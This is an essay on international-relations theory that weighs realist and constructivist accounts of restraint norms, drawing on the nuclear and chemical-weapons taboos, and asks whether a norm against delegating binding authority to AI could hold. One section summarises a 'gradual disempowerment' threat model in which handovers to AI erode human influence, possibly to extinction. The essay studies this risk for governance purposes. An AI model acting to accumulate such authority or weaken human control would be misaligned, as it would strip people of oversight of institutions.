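# Do restraint norms only track interests and deterrence? The realist objection and a norm against delegating authority to AI

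## Restraint norms, deterrence and the idea of keeping authority in human hands

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors will not do something they are able to do and might gain from. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether such norms have any force of their own, and the case they discuss most often is nuclear weapons. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at their peak in the 1980s. Few people foresaw this. In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow declared it certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a book on why the United States held back, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald adds that a weapon found useful in one war is usually used in the next.

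People who want to limit artificial intelligence often cite this record. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses of AI that opened at the United Nations in September 2025. As evidence that such limits are possible, they list several treaties, beginning with the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024) uses the stigma around nuclear weapons as a model for discouraging dangerous AI.

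Others who cite the same eighty years credit something other than a norm. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "this method has worked before", by which they mean a treaty that rests on leaders' fear for their own lives and is backed by military force. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) attributes the escape from nuclear disaster to statecraft, luck and sometimes the narrowest of margins. So even among people who want strict limits on AI, there is no agreement that a norm prevented nuclear disaster.

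Realists, who explain state behavior by power and security, go further. On their account, states left nuclear weapons unused because they feared retaliation, or because the weapons had little military use or using them had too many drawbacks, and the norm added nothing. If that is right, the nuclear record gives little reason to hope that a norm can restrain a practice that brings large benefits and that nobody is ready to punish.

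A version of this objection has already appeared in the AI debate. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that a treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan from building nuclear bombs, and that Washington cannot offer the guarantees a similar treaty on AI would need. This argument is about acquiring weapons, and more states can acquire a weapon without its being used more often. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown since 1945, but there have been no further nuclear attacks.

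### The terms of the dispute

The article *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right or wrong. Sailors, for example, expect a captain who hears a distress call to turn towards it, and they think badly of one who sails on. That norm demands an action, whereas a restraint norm forbids one that the actor is able to take and has something to gain from. An expectation that nobody will do something pointless is therefore not a restraint norm. The rule against killing prisoners of war is one, because the captors have the guns and would no longer have to feed and guard the prisoners if they killed them.

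A taboo is a restraint norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act an option. A family short of food, for example, does not consider cannibalism. Tannenwald takes the word from political and military leaders but warns that it overstates the strength of the early nuclear norm. The word implies an absolute prohibition that people observe without thinking and a belief that breaking it will bring awful consequences. No such taboo on nuclear weapons existed in March 1955, when President Eisenhower told reporters that a nuclear weapon was something to use in the same way as a bullet.

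A tradition of non-use is weaker than a taboo but could also keep a weapon in storage. It is a record of restraint that actors maintain because breaking the precedent would harm their interests. A government might see nothing wrong with a small nuclear strike and still hold back for fear of making it easier for others to do the same later. Its restraint would look the same as that of a government that found the idea unthinkable.

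Tannenwald insists that the nuclear taboo is the belief about non-use, not non-use itself. Eighty years without a nuclear attack cannot prove that a taboo exists, because leaders' fear, lack of interest or luck would have produced the same record. It is circular to cite non-use as evidence of the taboo and then use the taboo to explain non-use. The evidence has to come from what people thought and said when use was possible, including which arguments they raised, which ones they felt obliged to answer and what nobody proposed. Realists doubt that this can be done. In Tannenwald's account, they hold that a taboo either does not exist or does not differ in any useful way from the actors' interests and the pattern of non-use.

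An interest is something an actor wants and will make sacrifices to get or keep, such as open shipping lanes for a trading state. Deterrence prevents an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gains. The standard case is nuclear deterrence between the superpowers from around the late 1950s, when the United States began to be vulnerable to a Soviet nuclear strike and each side could expect a nuclear attack to bring nuclear retaliation. That would have been retaliation in kind, which means doing the same thing back to whoever broke the norm. Deterrence can also work through other penalties, such as a trade embargo or a conventional bombing campaign.

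A line of algebra helps to keep these apart. Let *G* be the gain from breach, meaning what an actor gets by breaking the norm before any penalty is counted. Let *C* be the size of the penalty and *p* the probability that it comes. An actor that does nothing except calculate will break the norm when

*G* > *p* × *C*.

Deterrence works on the right-hand side of the formula, by making the penalty larger or more certain. A norm can work there too. If a breach would bring protests at home and isolation abroad, the norm has a regulative effect: it raises *C* without changing what the actor wants. A norm may also have a constitutive effect, by helping to define the categories people think in, who they take themselves to be, and what they want. This changes *G*, or stops anyone from doing the calculation. Tannenwald's examples are the category of "weapons of mass destruction", which sets some weapons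 apart from the "conventional" ones that armies may use freely, and the idea that a "civilized" state does not use weapons of mass destruction.

Realists hold that states act on power and security interests, and that norms merely reflect these. Constructivists hold that shared ideas, including norms, help shape what states are and what they want. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, both once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology, but neither did. To explain this, a realist looks for a change in the threats they faced, the cost of a bomb programme, or the protection they could expect from others. A constructivist also asks how nuclear weapons stopped being something a country like Sweden would want.

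Realists, as Tannenwald describes them, claim that material factors are the only or main reason nuclear weapons have not been used. Tannenwald argues that no explanation is complete without the taboo, but does not claim that the taboo explains all or even most of the non-use. Both sides accept that deterrence operated between Washington and Moscow, so evidence of it does not settle their disagreement.

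### Building AI, using it and handing it authority

Proposals to restrain AI aim at different things, and the nuclear comparison fits some of them better than others.

Some people want to stop the building of very capable systems. Browne's article, for example, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would be vastly more capable than humans in every domain. The nuclear parallel to such a ban is mostly the control of materials. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds AI and nuclear weapons more different than alike but sees one fortunate similarity in their dependence on finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can try to track.

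Using AI as a tool differs from delegating authority to it. A lawyer who asks a model to draft a contract, then reads and edits the draft before sending it to the client, has used AI but still decided what to send. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents.

Delegating authority to AI means letting an AI system make binding decisions that no human effectively reviews or can reverse. A court would be delegating authority if it let a model's rulings stand without a judge examining them. Kulveit and colleagues think it conceivable that AI will one day make judicial decisions. From here on, "human-authority norm" means a restraint norm against delegating authority to AI in government, war, law or the running of firms. Such a norm would cover only delegation, so a laboratory could still train a stronger model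 and a lawyer could still use it.

The definition depends heavily on the word "effectively". An official who approves several hundred machine recommendations a day without reading them has delegated the decisions, even if the official is formally responsible for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder-looking version at the level of a whole state, where politicians formally decide but rely on AI to advise them on what to legislate, draft the laws, and even explain what the law already is. Humans who do review the system's reasoning may need other AI systems to follow it. The line between using AI and delegating to it is therefore less clear than the line between firing a nuclear weapon and not firing one. Delegation also requires no material like uranium that an inspector could count at a border, since a court can simply start to follow a model's rulings.

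Governments have already drawn a line on nuclear launch authority. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives delegating that authority to AI as an example of a possible prohibition, and notes that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision. Some official language is now much broader. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office (2026) published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His chief worry was AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. Building such AI would also involve delegating authority, because somebody would have to let the system decide what its successor should be like.

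### Why some people want such a norm

The reason to keep nuclear launch under human authority is fairly obvious, since one bad decision could kill millions of people. The case for a general norm of human authority is less familiar. *Gradual Disempowerment* sets it out most fully, using the term to mean the loss of human influence through many separate handovers to AI, each attractive on its own.

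Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. A firm needs workers, and its customers mostly have money because somebody else needs their work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so a ruler who neglects the population too badly loses the means of ruling.

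If AI can do the work, firms and governments could carry on without most people's labour. The deliberate controls would weaken too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one, because influence over one system can be used to gain influence over another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would stop them. Even a well-meant correction may shift the problem elsewhere. A state that replaces lost wages with AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over citizens who once had leverage over it. If this continues, people will eventually be unable to command resources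 or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction could plausibly follow.

Any of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so the paper argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The argument is a chain of mechanisms. There is historical evidence for some of the links, but nobody has observed the whole chain. One of the paper's own figures could make a reader doubt the argument. Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. The paper responds that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. The argument depends heavily on this claim about future capabilities.

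Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues list cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough. They write that such measures will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that keeps to the restriction may fall behind one that does not. They are not writing as realists, but this reasoning resembles the realist's.

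### What would settle it

The historical half of the dispute depends on cases where the realist and constructivist explanations predict different things. Fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards an enemy who has no means of retaliating, so it matters whether nuclear powers held back in such wars and what reasons their leaders gave. It also matters whether the weapons that states gave up were useful to them. If chemical weapons were ineffective, no norm is needed to explain why states rarely used them in war. Researchers can also use surveys and war games to put people in situations where breaking a norm would clearly be to their advantage, and count how many still refuse. If some governments kept to a norm even when doing so greatly harmed their interests, it is harder to argue that norms only follow interests.

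Even if the history clearly supported the constructivists, that result would not automatically carry over to AI. The incentive to delegate would depend on how much a ministry, an army or a firm would gain, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone who noticed would have a reason to impose a penalty. In the formula, *G* may be large while *p* and *C* are both small, so a norm that worked only by adding to the penalty would have to add a great deal to offset the gain. The remaining possibility is a constitutive effect, in which governments and firms come to want human authority for its own sake or no longer treat its surrender as an option. Whether a norm can do that to an actor under competitive pressure is the hardest of these questions to test in advance.

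## The realist case: restraint follows power, fear and usefulness

Realists doubt that a state under competitive pressure can safely base important decisions on a norm. The Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer gave one of the best-known statements of the reasons in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), which starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state can do some harm to the others, and none can be sure what the others intend. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so but sometimes miscalculate.

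None of these assumptions is alarming by itself, and the one about motives is purely defensive. Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves and gather as much power as they can relative to their rivals. He writes that "it pays to be selfish in a self-help world". A state that gives up an advantage out of decency cannot know that the others will do the same, and it may not survive if they don't.

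Mearsheimer was writing about international institutions, not weapons taboos. He defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and many of the theorists he criticises treat norms as the foundation of those rules, so his argument covers norms too. He thinks the strongest states create and shape the rules to keep or increase their power. For example, he accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but regards it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and attributes Europe's stability to the balance of power between the two sides.

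Mearsheimer accepts that states can hold back. After the defeat of Napoleon, the great powers of Europe managed their relations fairly well from 1815 to 1823. Mearsheimer explains this by a rough balance of power, which left them little to gain from attacking one another, by the victors' liking for the status quo, and by their weariness after a destructive war. He argues that such arrangements decay as power shifts and states forget the damage war does, and this one finally collapsed with the Crimean War. A realist expects the same of restraint in general, which should last only as long as states give up little by it. Mearsheimer adds that states which have won a war together are likely to find collective action appealing and to carry the idea into peacetime. This part of his explanation fits realism less well, because it seems to rest more on a shared idea than on a material fact.

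Mearsheimer assumes that states calculate, but Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the previous generation, did not rely on that assumption. Mearsheimer recounts in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and relied on selection instead. States that follow successful practices tend to rise, and those that do not "fall by the wayside". On this account, states often ignore the balance of power and suffer for it.

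If a state passes up a large advantage for the sake of a norm, that counts against Mearsheimer's theory. Waltz's theory allows for such a state but predicts that it will fall behind rivals with fewer scruples, so a historian would have to look at what happened to it afterwards. This selection may be slow. A firm that refuses a profitable practice can go bankrupt within a year or two, but a great power that loses a distant war is usually still a great power when the war ends. A costly norm could therefore survive among the strongest states for decades even if Waltz was right.

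Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford, came to a similar view of norms by studying history. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he argues that international politics has always combined longstanding norms with frequent violations of them. One of these norms is that outsiders should have no authority inside another state's borders. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), Krasner gives examples of violations. Committees of bondholders regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century, the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans, and the Soviet Union imposed communist regimes on its satellites. According to Krasner, every major peace treaty since 1648 has breached the sovereign state model in some way.

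Krasner explains this with a distinction from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. Someone following a logic of consequences picks the action with the best expected results, while someone following a logic of appropriateness asks what a person in their position is supposed to do. Krasner holds that states usually follow the logic of consequences. No higher authority can stop a ruler who breaks a norm, and strong states can coerce weak ones. Norms also conflict, since a government cannot always both respect non-intervention and enforce human rights. And rulers depend on people at home, who may not share the international norm.

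Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, objects that Krasner's book offers no yardstick for comparing violations of sovereignty with the occasions on which states respected it. Without one, a long list of violations does not show that states usually violate sovereignty. The nuclear case raises a further difficulty, because Krasner's evidence concerns a norm that states break all the time. A realist who thinks norms are generally this weak has to explain the clean record of the norm against nuclear use by arguing that no government ever had enough to gain from breaking it.

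### Fear of retaliation, lack of use and other costs

Realists often fail to distinguish between fear of retaliation, lack of military usefulness and other material disadvantages as explanations for restraint. But these explanations lead to different predictions, and evidence for one can count against another.

If fear of retaliation explains restraint, states should avoid using a weapon against enemies who can hit back hard and use it against those who cannot. They should also be more willing to use it when they think a first strike would destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. Even a defenceless enemy may have an armed protector who would retaliate on its behalf, and historians can check the records of leaders' discussions to see whether they expected this.

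If a weapon goes unused because it is useless, it should stay in storage whoever the enemy is. Officers should show little interest in it and not ask to use it when a war goes badly. They should change their minds once somebody finds a suitable target or builds a better version. A large stockpile with detailed plans for using it is hard to reconcile with uselessness, although a government may keep a weapon only for the threat. People can also disagree about how useful a weapon was, as they do about poison gas.

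Other material drawbacks include fallout on land that the army wants to occupy, using up a small stockpile that a government may need later, and frightened allies closing bases. If drawbacks like these explain restraint, it should vary with circumstances such as the wind or the number of bombs available. We would also expect governments to try to remove these drawbacks, for example by designing smaller weapons with less fallout, and then to use the new weapons.

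Realists can reasonably explain restraint in one war by fear and in another by the weapon's uselessness, since states may hold back for different reasons at different times. But this makes their position hard to test. If a critic shows that a government had no reason to fear retaliation, realists can reply that the weapon would not have helped. They can cite the fallout if the critic finds a general who asked for the weapon. If realists choose among these explanations only after they know that the weapon stayed in storage, they can account for any case of restraint. A fair test has to begin with what the leaders believed about retaliation and the weapon's usefulness and drawbacks before they decided.

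### How much realists claim

The strong realist claim is that norms have no effect on what states do. The weak claim is that norms have some effect but give way when the stakes are high. Realists do not always separate the two. Mearsheimer writes that institutions "have no independent effect on state behavior" and, two sentences later, that they matter "only on the margins", which is still a small effect. His central conclusion is that institutions have "minimal influence", which is closer to the weak claim.

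Krasner is also less absolute than his reputation suggests. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, calls him a "subversive Realist" who keeps borrowing from rival schools. Krasner ends his book on sovereignty with the remark that, where actors hold different norms, "clubs can always be trump". The remark describes what the strong can do, and leaves open that they sometimes hold back. Keohane recounts that Krasner went further in the early 1980s, arguing that international rules, once established, can change the interests and even the relative power of the states that made them.

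One clear case of a state giving up a large net gain because of a norm would refute the strong claim. A realist could still defend the weak claim by answering that the stakes were too low. To challenge the weak claim, a critic needs cases in which restraint held even as the gain became very large. The weak claim is more plausible than the strong one, and it is nearly as discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a lucrative practice.

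### Why good compliance proves little

A natural reply to realists is that states mostly keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes built a theory on this observation. They attributed most violations to vague treaties, governments that lacked the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody could control. They recommended help and consultation, and thought sanctions were costly and mostly irrelevant.

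Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments choose their treaties in a similar way, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

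Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. For an agreement between them to hold, a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating. The countries can sustain an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent if each answers cheating with two rounds of high tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if any violation ended the agreement for ever, the countries could sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

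They then find that many real treaties required little. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States had none under construction at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. The second agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its members cheated. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

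Some evidence counts against the realist case. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement, and one of them reduced strategic warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but suggest that the cuts may be less deep than they look because they are measured against the arms production of a political system that has since disappeared. That reply is weak for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

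The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner make a related argument about customary international law, the law that grows out of what states habitually do. They think much apparent obedience to custom is only coincidence of interest. Two navies may leave coastal fishing boats alone because small boats are not worth the effort of seizing them. A lawyer who sees only the pattern may infer a rule, even though both navies would have acted the same way without one.

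The argument about treaties does not apply directly to the norm against using nuclear weapons, because governments did not negotiate that norm as they would a tariff treaty. But a similar selection effect may operate on norms, since a prohibition spreads most easily when few governments want to do what it forbids. Governments could then comply for a long time without giving up very much. Norms might also restrain governments that strongly wanted to do what was forbidden, but nobody could tell until such a case arose.

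### When an actor breaks a norm

To state the realist claim exactly, it helps to split the costs in the earlier formula into more parts. An actor breaks a norm when

*G* > *pS* + *R* + *M*.

*G* is still the gain from breach. *S* is the size of any deliberate punishment by others, and *p* is its probability. *R* is the loss of reputation, which is treated as certain on the assumption that everyone will learn of the breach. *M* is the actor's own aversion to the act, measured by the gain it would give up to avoid it. Losses caused by the act itself, such as fallout on the attacker's own troops, count as deductions within *G*.

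In these terms, the strong realist claim is that *M* = 0. The weak claim is that *M* can be above zero, but a large enough *G* will outweigh it. A taboo would be a very large *M*, or a case in which nobody makes the calculation. Downs and colleagues leave *M* out of their tariff model, in which only punishment holds an agreement together.

Suppose an actor who breaches a norm has a one in ten chance of being punished, would lose 200 if punished, and would lose 30 through damage to its reputation. The expected loss from punishment is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the total expected loss, leaving out any aversion to the breach, is 50. If the gain from breach is 40, even an actor with no scruples holds back. The actor need not hold the norm itself to show this restraint, so an observer cannot infer anything about *M* from it.

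If the gain rises to 100, an actor with *M* = 0 goes ahead, because 100 is more than 50. An actor that holds back anyway must have an *M* of at least 50, so the strong claim is false for that actor. If an actor breaks the norm, its *M* must be below 50, but it could still be 10 or 45. So a breach does not prove the strong claim either, and we would also expect one if the weak claim were true.

This is why only tempting cases can test the realist position. Eighty years of apparently perfect obedience would still fit *M* = 0 if the gain never rose above 50. A single year in which the gain reached 100 and no violation followed would be better evidence for a norm than all the others.

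Real cases come without numbers, and *M* is easy to overestimate because it is whatever remains after the other losses are subtracted. If the actor believed the chance of punishment was 0.35 rather than 0.1, the expected punishment would be 70. Adding the loss of reputation would bring the total to 100, which would explain the restraint without any aversion. A realist can also argue that the gain looked smaller to the decision-makers. The case for a norm is therefore stronger with some direct sign of aversion, such as an official who opposed the weapon despite thinking it would work. The formula also takes *G* as given, whereas constructivists such as Wendt (1995) hold that actors' interests are partly social products.

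The two sides also disagree about which of them can count *R*, the loss of reputation, in its favor. A realist argues that a government protecting its reputation is looking after its interests, because a state that loses its good name may lose allies, bases and trade. A constructivist replies that the loss exists only because other people hold a norm, since nobody thinks worse of a state for firing an ordinary shell. Allies might also distance themselves from a state that used a forbidden weapon because they now thought it reckless, even if they didn't morally disapprove.

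The disagreement affects even the easy case. Without the 30 for reputation, the actor in the example would lose only 20 by breaking the norm and gain 40, so it breaks it. Its restraint depended on how other people would react, though not on any scruple of its own. Krasner's version of realism makes the distinction even less clear. Philpott points out that Krasner counts domestic demands for human rights among the interests that rulers serve. On that view, a president who privately sees nothing wrong with a nuclear strike, but holds back because voters would be appalled, is following the logic of consequences, although the voters are not.

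## The constructivist case: norms help to make the interests

Constructivists base their reply to realism on cases like the president who holds back because voters would be appalled. They accept that the president is protecting an interest, but object that realists seldom ask where such interests come from, or why a state finds some losses unbearable but not others.

### Wendt's answer to Mearsheimer

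*Constructing International Politics* (Wendt 1995) is a direct reply to Mearsheimer's article. Wendt accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that fear and power-seeking follow from them. He writes that he cannot be certain he will walk to class safely, but that the possibility of an attack does not make one likely.

Wendt argues that how states respond to uncertainty depends on what they have learned to expect of each other. Five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones, although a count of warheads would suggest the opposite. Wendt, Ronald Jepperson and Peter Katzenstein make the same point about Canada and Cuba in a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), a collection of constructivist studies. The two countries have roughly comparable material power relative to the United States, yet Canada is an ally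 and Cuba a threat.

A realist can answer that Cuba was a Soviet ally for three decades, which made it dangerous whatever Americans thought of it. This answer works for the Cold War but less well for the years after 1991, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington still treated Cuba as an enemy. Wendt says that to win the general argument, realists would have to show either that deeper material conditions cause the shared understandings or that weapons have a meaning of their own that nobody can ignore. He complains that they instead keep adding social facts to a material theory, as when Mearsheimer remarks that some states are especially friendly for historical or ideological reasons.

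In Wendt's sense, a social structure constitutes an actor if the actor could not have certain properties without it. A state, for example, is sovereign only within a practice of mutual recognition. This differs from causation, in which the cause and its effect exist separately, like a spark and a fire.

Wendt questions Waltz's claim that competition weeds out states with unsuccessful practices. He asks why weak states are not disappearing everywhere if power decides survival. He cites David Strang's argument that states which others recognise as sovereign are more likely to survive than unrecognised ones. If Strang is right, survival depends partly on a norm, and competition does not always favour ruthless states.

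Wendt also treats hostility between states as a product of shared ideas. Two states that expect to be enemies will arm, and each will take the other's weapons as proof that it was right. He adds that such expectations can become so entrenched that no state can change them.

### Regulative, constitutive and permissive effects

Tannenwald describes regulative, constitutive and permissive effects of norms. The restraint on John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was regulative because he still wanted to be able to use the atomic bomb. In 1953 he told colleagues that the United States could not use it given the state of world opinion at the time, and should therefore try to change that opinion.

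The constitutive effects of norms include shaping the categories people think in. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, told State Department planners about imaginary weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion to drive metal projectiles at the enemy. The target would suffer only the effects of a conventional attack. The planners opposed the idea unanimously. They still opposed it when Cohen described a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. He concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in anger at all, wherever it happened and whatever it did to the target.

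Cohen was an enthusiast recalling his own failure, so he may have made his audience sound less reasonable than it was. He also reports that the planners objected on political grounds. If the planners were thinking of how foreigners and voters would react, some of the effect was regulative. But those foreigners and voters would have been reacting to the word "nuclear", since the damage was conventional.

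Permissive effects are a kind of constitutive effect. When a norm marks one practice as unacceptable, people may pay less attention to others that do similar harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition did not use nuclear weapons against Iraq, but it used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear bomb. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians died from disease and a lack of food, clean water and medical care. Tannenwald found that officials mostly argued that other weapons could now do equivalent damage without the moral drawback, rather than that nuclear weapons were too destructive.

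The political scientist Richard Price wrote a history of the norm against chemical weapons. In his 2013 Duck of Minerva blog post *Taboo or Not Taboo*, he accepts that the chemical taboo has likewise helped to make "conventional" weapons seem normal. He doubts that death by gas is necessarily worse than other deaths in war, but he still wants to keep the taboo.

Permissive effects are hard to explain if a weapons norm simply expresses horror at destruction, because that horror should extend to everything equally destructive. They also mean that everyone can obey a norm while the harm it was supposed to prevent happens by other means.

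### How deterrence comes to depend on a norm

The most ambitious constructivist argument is about deterrence, the realists' own explanation for restraint. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Price and Tannenwald ask what makes a threatened harm unacceptable to the state being threatened.

States at war accept terrible losses, so a threat of heavy damage deters only if leaders consider that damage unacceptable. The physical scale of the damage does not settle whether they will. In the early nuclear years, a few bombs seemed enough to deter an attack, but strategists later thought deterrence required a much higher level of destruction. Price and Tannenwald argue that what leaders consider unacceptable depends partly on how they classify the weapon, and that norms help shape this classification. An explanation based on fear of retaliation therefore already relies on the norm and cannot fully replace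 it.

Their main example is poison gas in the Second World War. Each side warned that it would answer gas with gas, and historians give these warnings part of the credit for the absence of gas from the fighting between the Western Allies and Germany. But the same governments could also retaliate for incendiary raids on cities and submarine attacks on civilian shipping, and those went ahead anyway. People also feared bombing, and the political scientist George Quester found that writers before 1945 were already describing conventional air war in terms such as "deterrence" and "balance of terror". Why, then, should the fear of gas have been the stronger restraint? Price and Tannenwald answer that statesmen had spent decades setting gas apart, until its use became a threshold of great political importance.

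In the breach condition, *S* stands for the punishment. It can be written as

*S* = *w* × *D*,

where *D* is the physical damage and *w* is the weight that the leader gives to each unit of it. Suppose a leader expects a fire raid and a gas raid to kill 10,000 people each, and would accept the fire raid as the price of an offensive but not the gas raid. Then *w* is higher for gas, and the number of dead cannot explain why. A purely material theory of deterrence needs *w* to stay the same for equal harm, or to vary only with physical facts such as how painful the deaths are.

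Classification can also decide whether outsiders punish anyone. An article on Syria published by the American Legion (2013), a veterans' organisation, points out that the use of gas moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. The response was not automatic. The Reagan administration had played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, and the article argues that events in Syria would have gone very differently if President Obama had done the same.

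The wartime pattern can also be explained with less appeal to morality. A country whose cities are already being bombed has little more to fear from a threat to bomb them, but it can still hope to avoid gas. "No gas" is also an easier limit to recognise than "not too much bombing". Leaders who felt no revulsion at gas could have kept to the limit for these reasons. These reasons are better at explaining why the limit lasted than why it applied to gas in the first place. Price and Tannenwald therefore have good grounds for saying that deterrence relied on a shared classification, but the example does not prove that leaders thought gas was wrong.

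### Does destructive power explain the dread?

The simpler theory that people dread these weapons because of what they do is unconvincing for gas. Price and Tannenwald note that no other recent innovation in offensive warfare was so easy to defend against. They quote a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which judged that to a dispassionate observer the chemical threat between the world wars did not differ markedly from that of high explosives. Few governments were dispassionate, and unprotected civilians had more to fear from gas than soldiers with masks did, but high explosives killed civilians too.

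Nuclear weapons are a harder case for constructivists, as Price and Tannenwald admit. They point out that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did less damage than the Tokyo firestorms a few months earlier, and that most Americans supported using them. The stigma came later, when both superpowers were developing thermonuclear weapons, whose power seemed to violate every idea of proportion. So on their account destructive power helped to create the norm, but it does not explain why the norm came to cover even small nuclear weapons.

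Realists answer that a small nuclear strike might lead to a large one. That is a strong reason for caution against a nuclear-armed enemy, but it does not apply where there is no enemy. In the 1970s some people proposed generating electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling reported that American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected the idea almost universally, and that he had seen them dismiss it without argument, as if the objections were obvious. This is one observer's impression, and the specialists may have had practical objections in mind, such as the difficulty of guarding a supply of small bombs. But if their objections were mainly practical, it is odd that nobody stated them.

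### Is the argument circular?

Critics of constructivism have long suspected that no outcome could prove it wrong. If a state holds back, constructivists can say that a norm shaped its interests, and if it goes ahead, they can say that some other norm shaped them differently. In the preface to the 1996 collection, Katzenstein reports that realist colleagues accused the project of making "nonfalsifiable claims" and of describing events after the fact.

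At the most general level the critics are right, because no observation could refute the bare statement that norms help to make interests. The same is true of the statement that states pursue their interests. Finnemore and Wendt (2024), in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New*, describe constructivism as a social theory, comparable to rational choice theory, and not as a theory of politics. Someone who uses either theory has to specify who the actors are and what they want before there is anything to test. The claim that stigma made wartime leaders fear gas more than fire is specific enough to be refuted, and Finnemore and Wendt say that constructivists should test such claims against rival hypotheses.

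Testing constructivist claims requires a measure of the norm that is independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Paul Kowert and Jeffrey Legro make this point in a critical chapter of Katzenstein's collection. They add that realists have the same difficulty with interests. Officials may lie about what their state wants, and an observer who infers its wants from its actions cannot then use them to explain those actions. This is a fair criticism of realists, but it does not solve the constructivists' measurement problem.

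The excuses people make for breaking a norm are a better measure of its strength. When Germany used chlorine in the First World War, it argued openly that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with howitzers. When the US Senate debated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, Senator David Reed opposed the ban, arguing that gas was kinder than bullets and bayonets. Iraq did not admit using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s, and then said that it supported the general rule against it. Price and Tannenwald infer that the norm had grown stronger, because nobody was still defending gas as humane. This evidence does not depend on states holding back, since both Germany and Iraq used gas. But it does not show what the Iraqi leaders believed, because a government that expects punishment will also hide what it has done.

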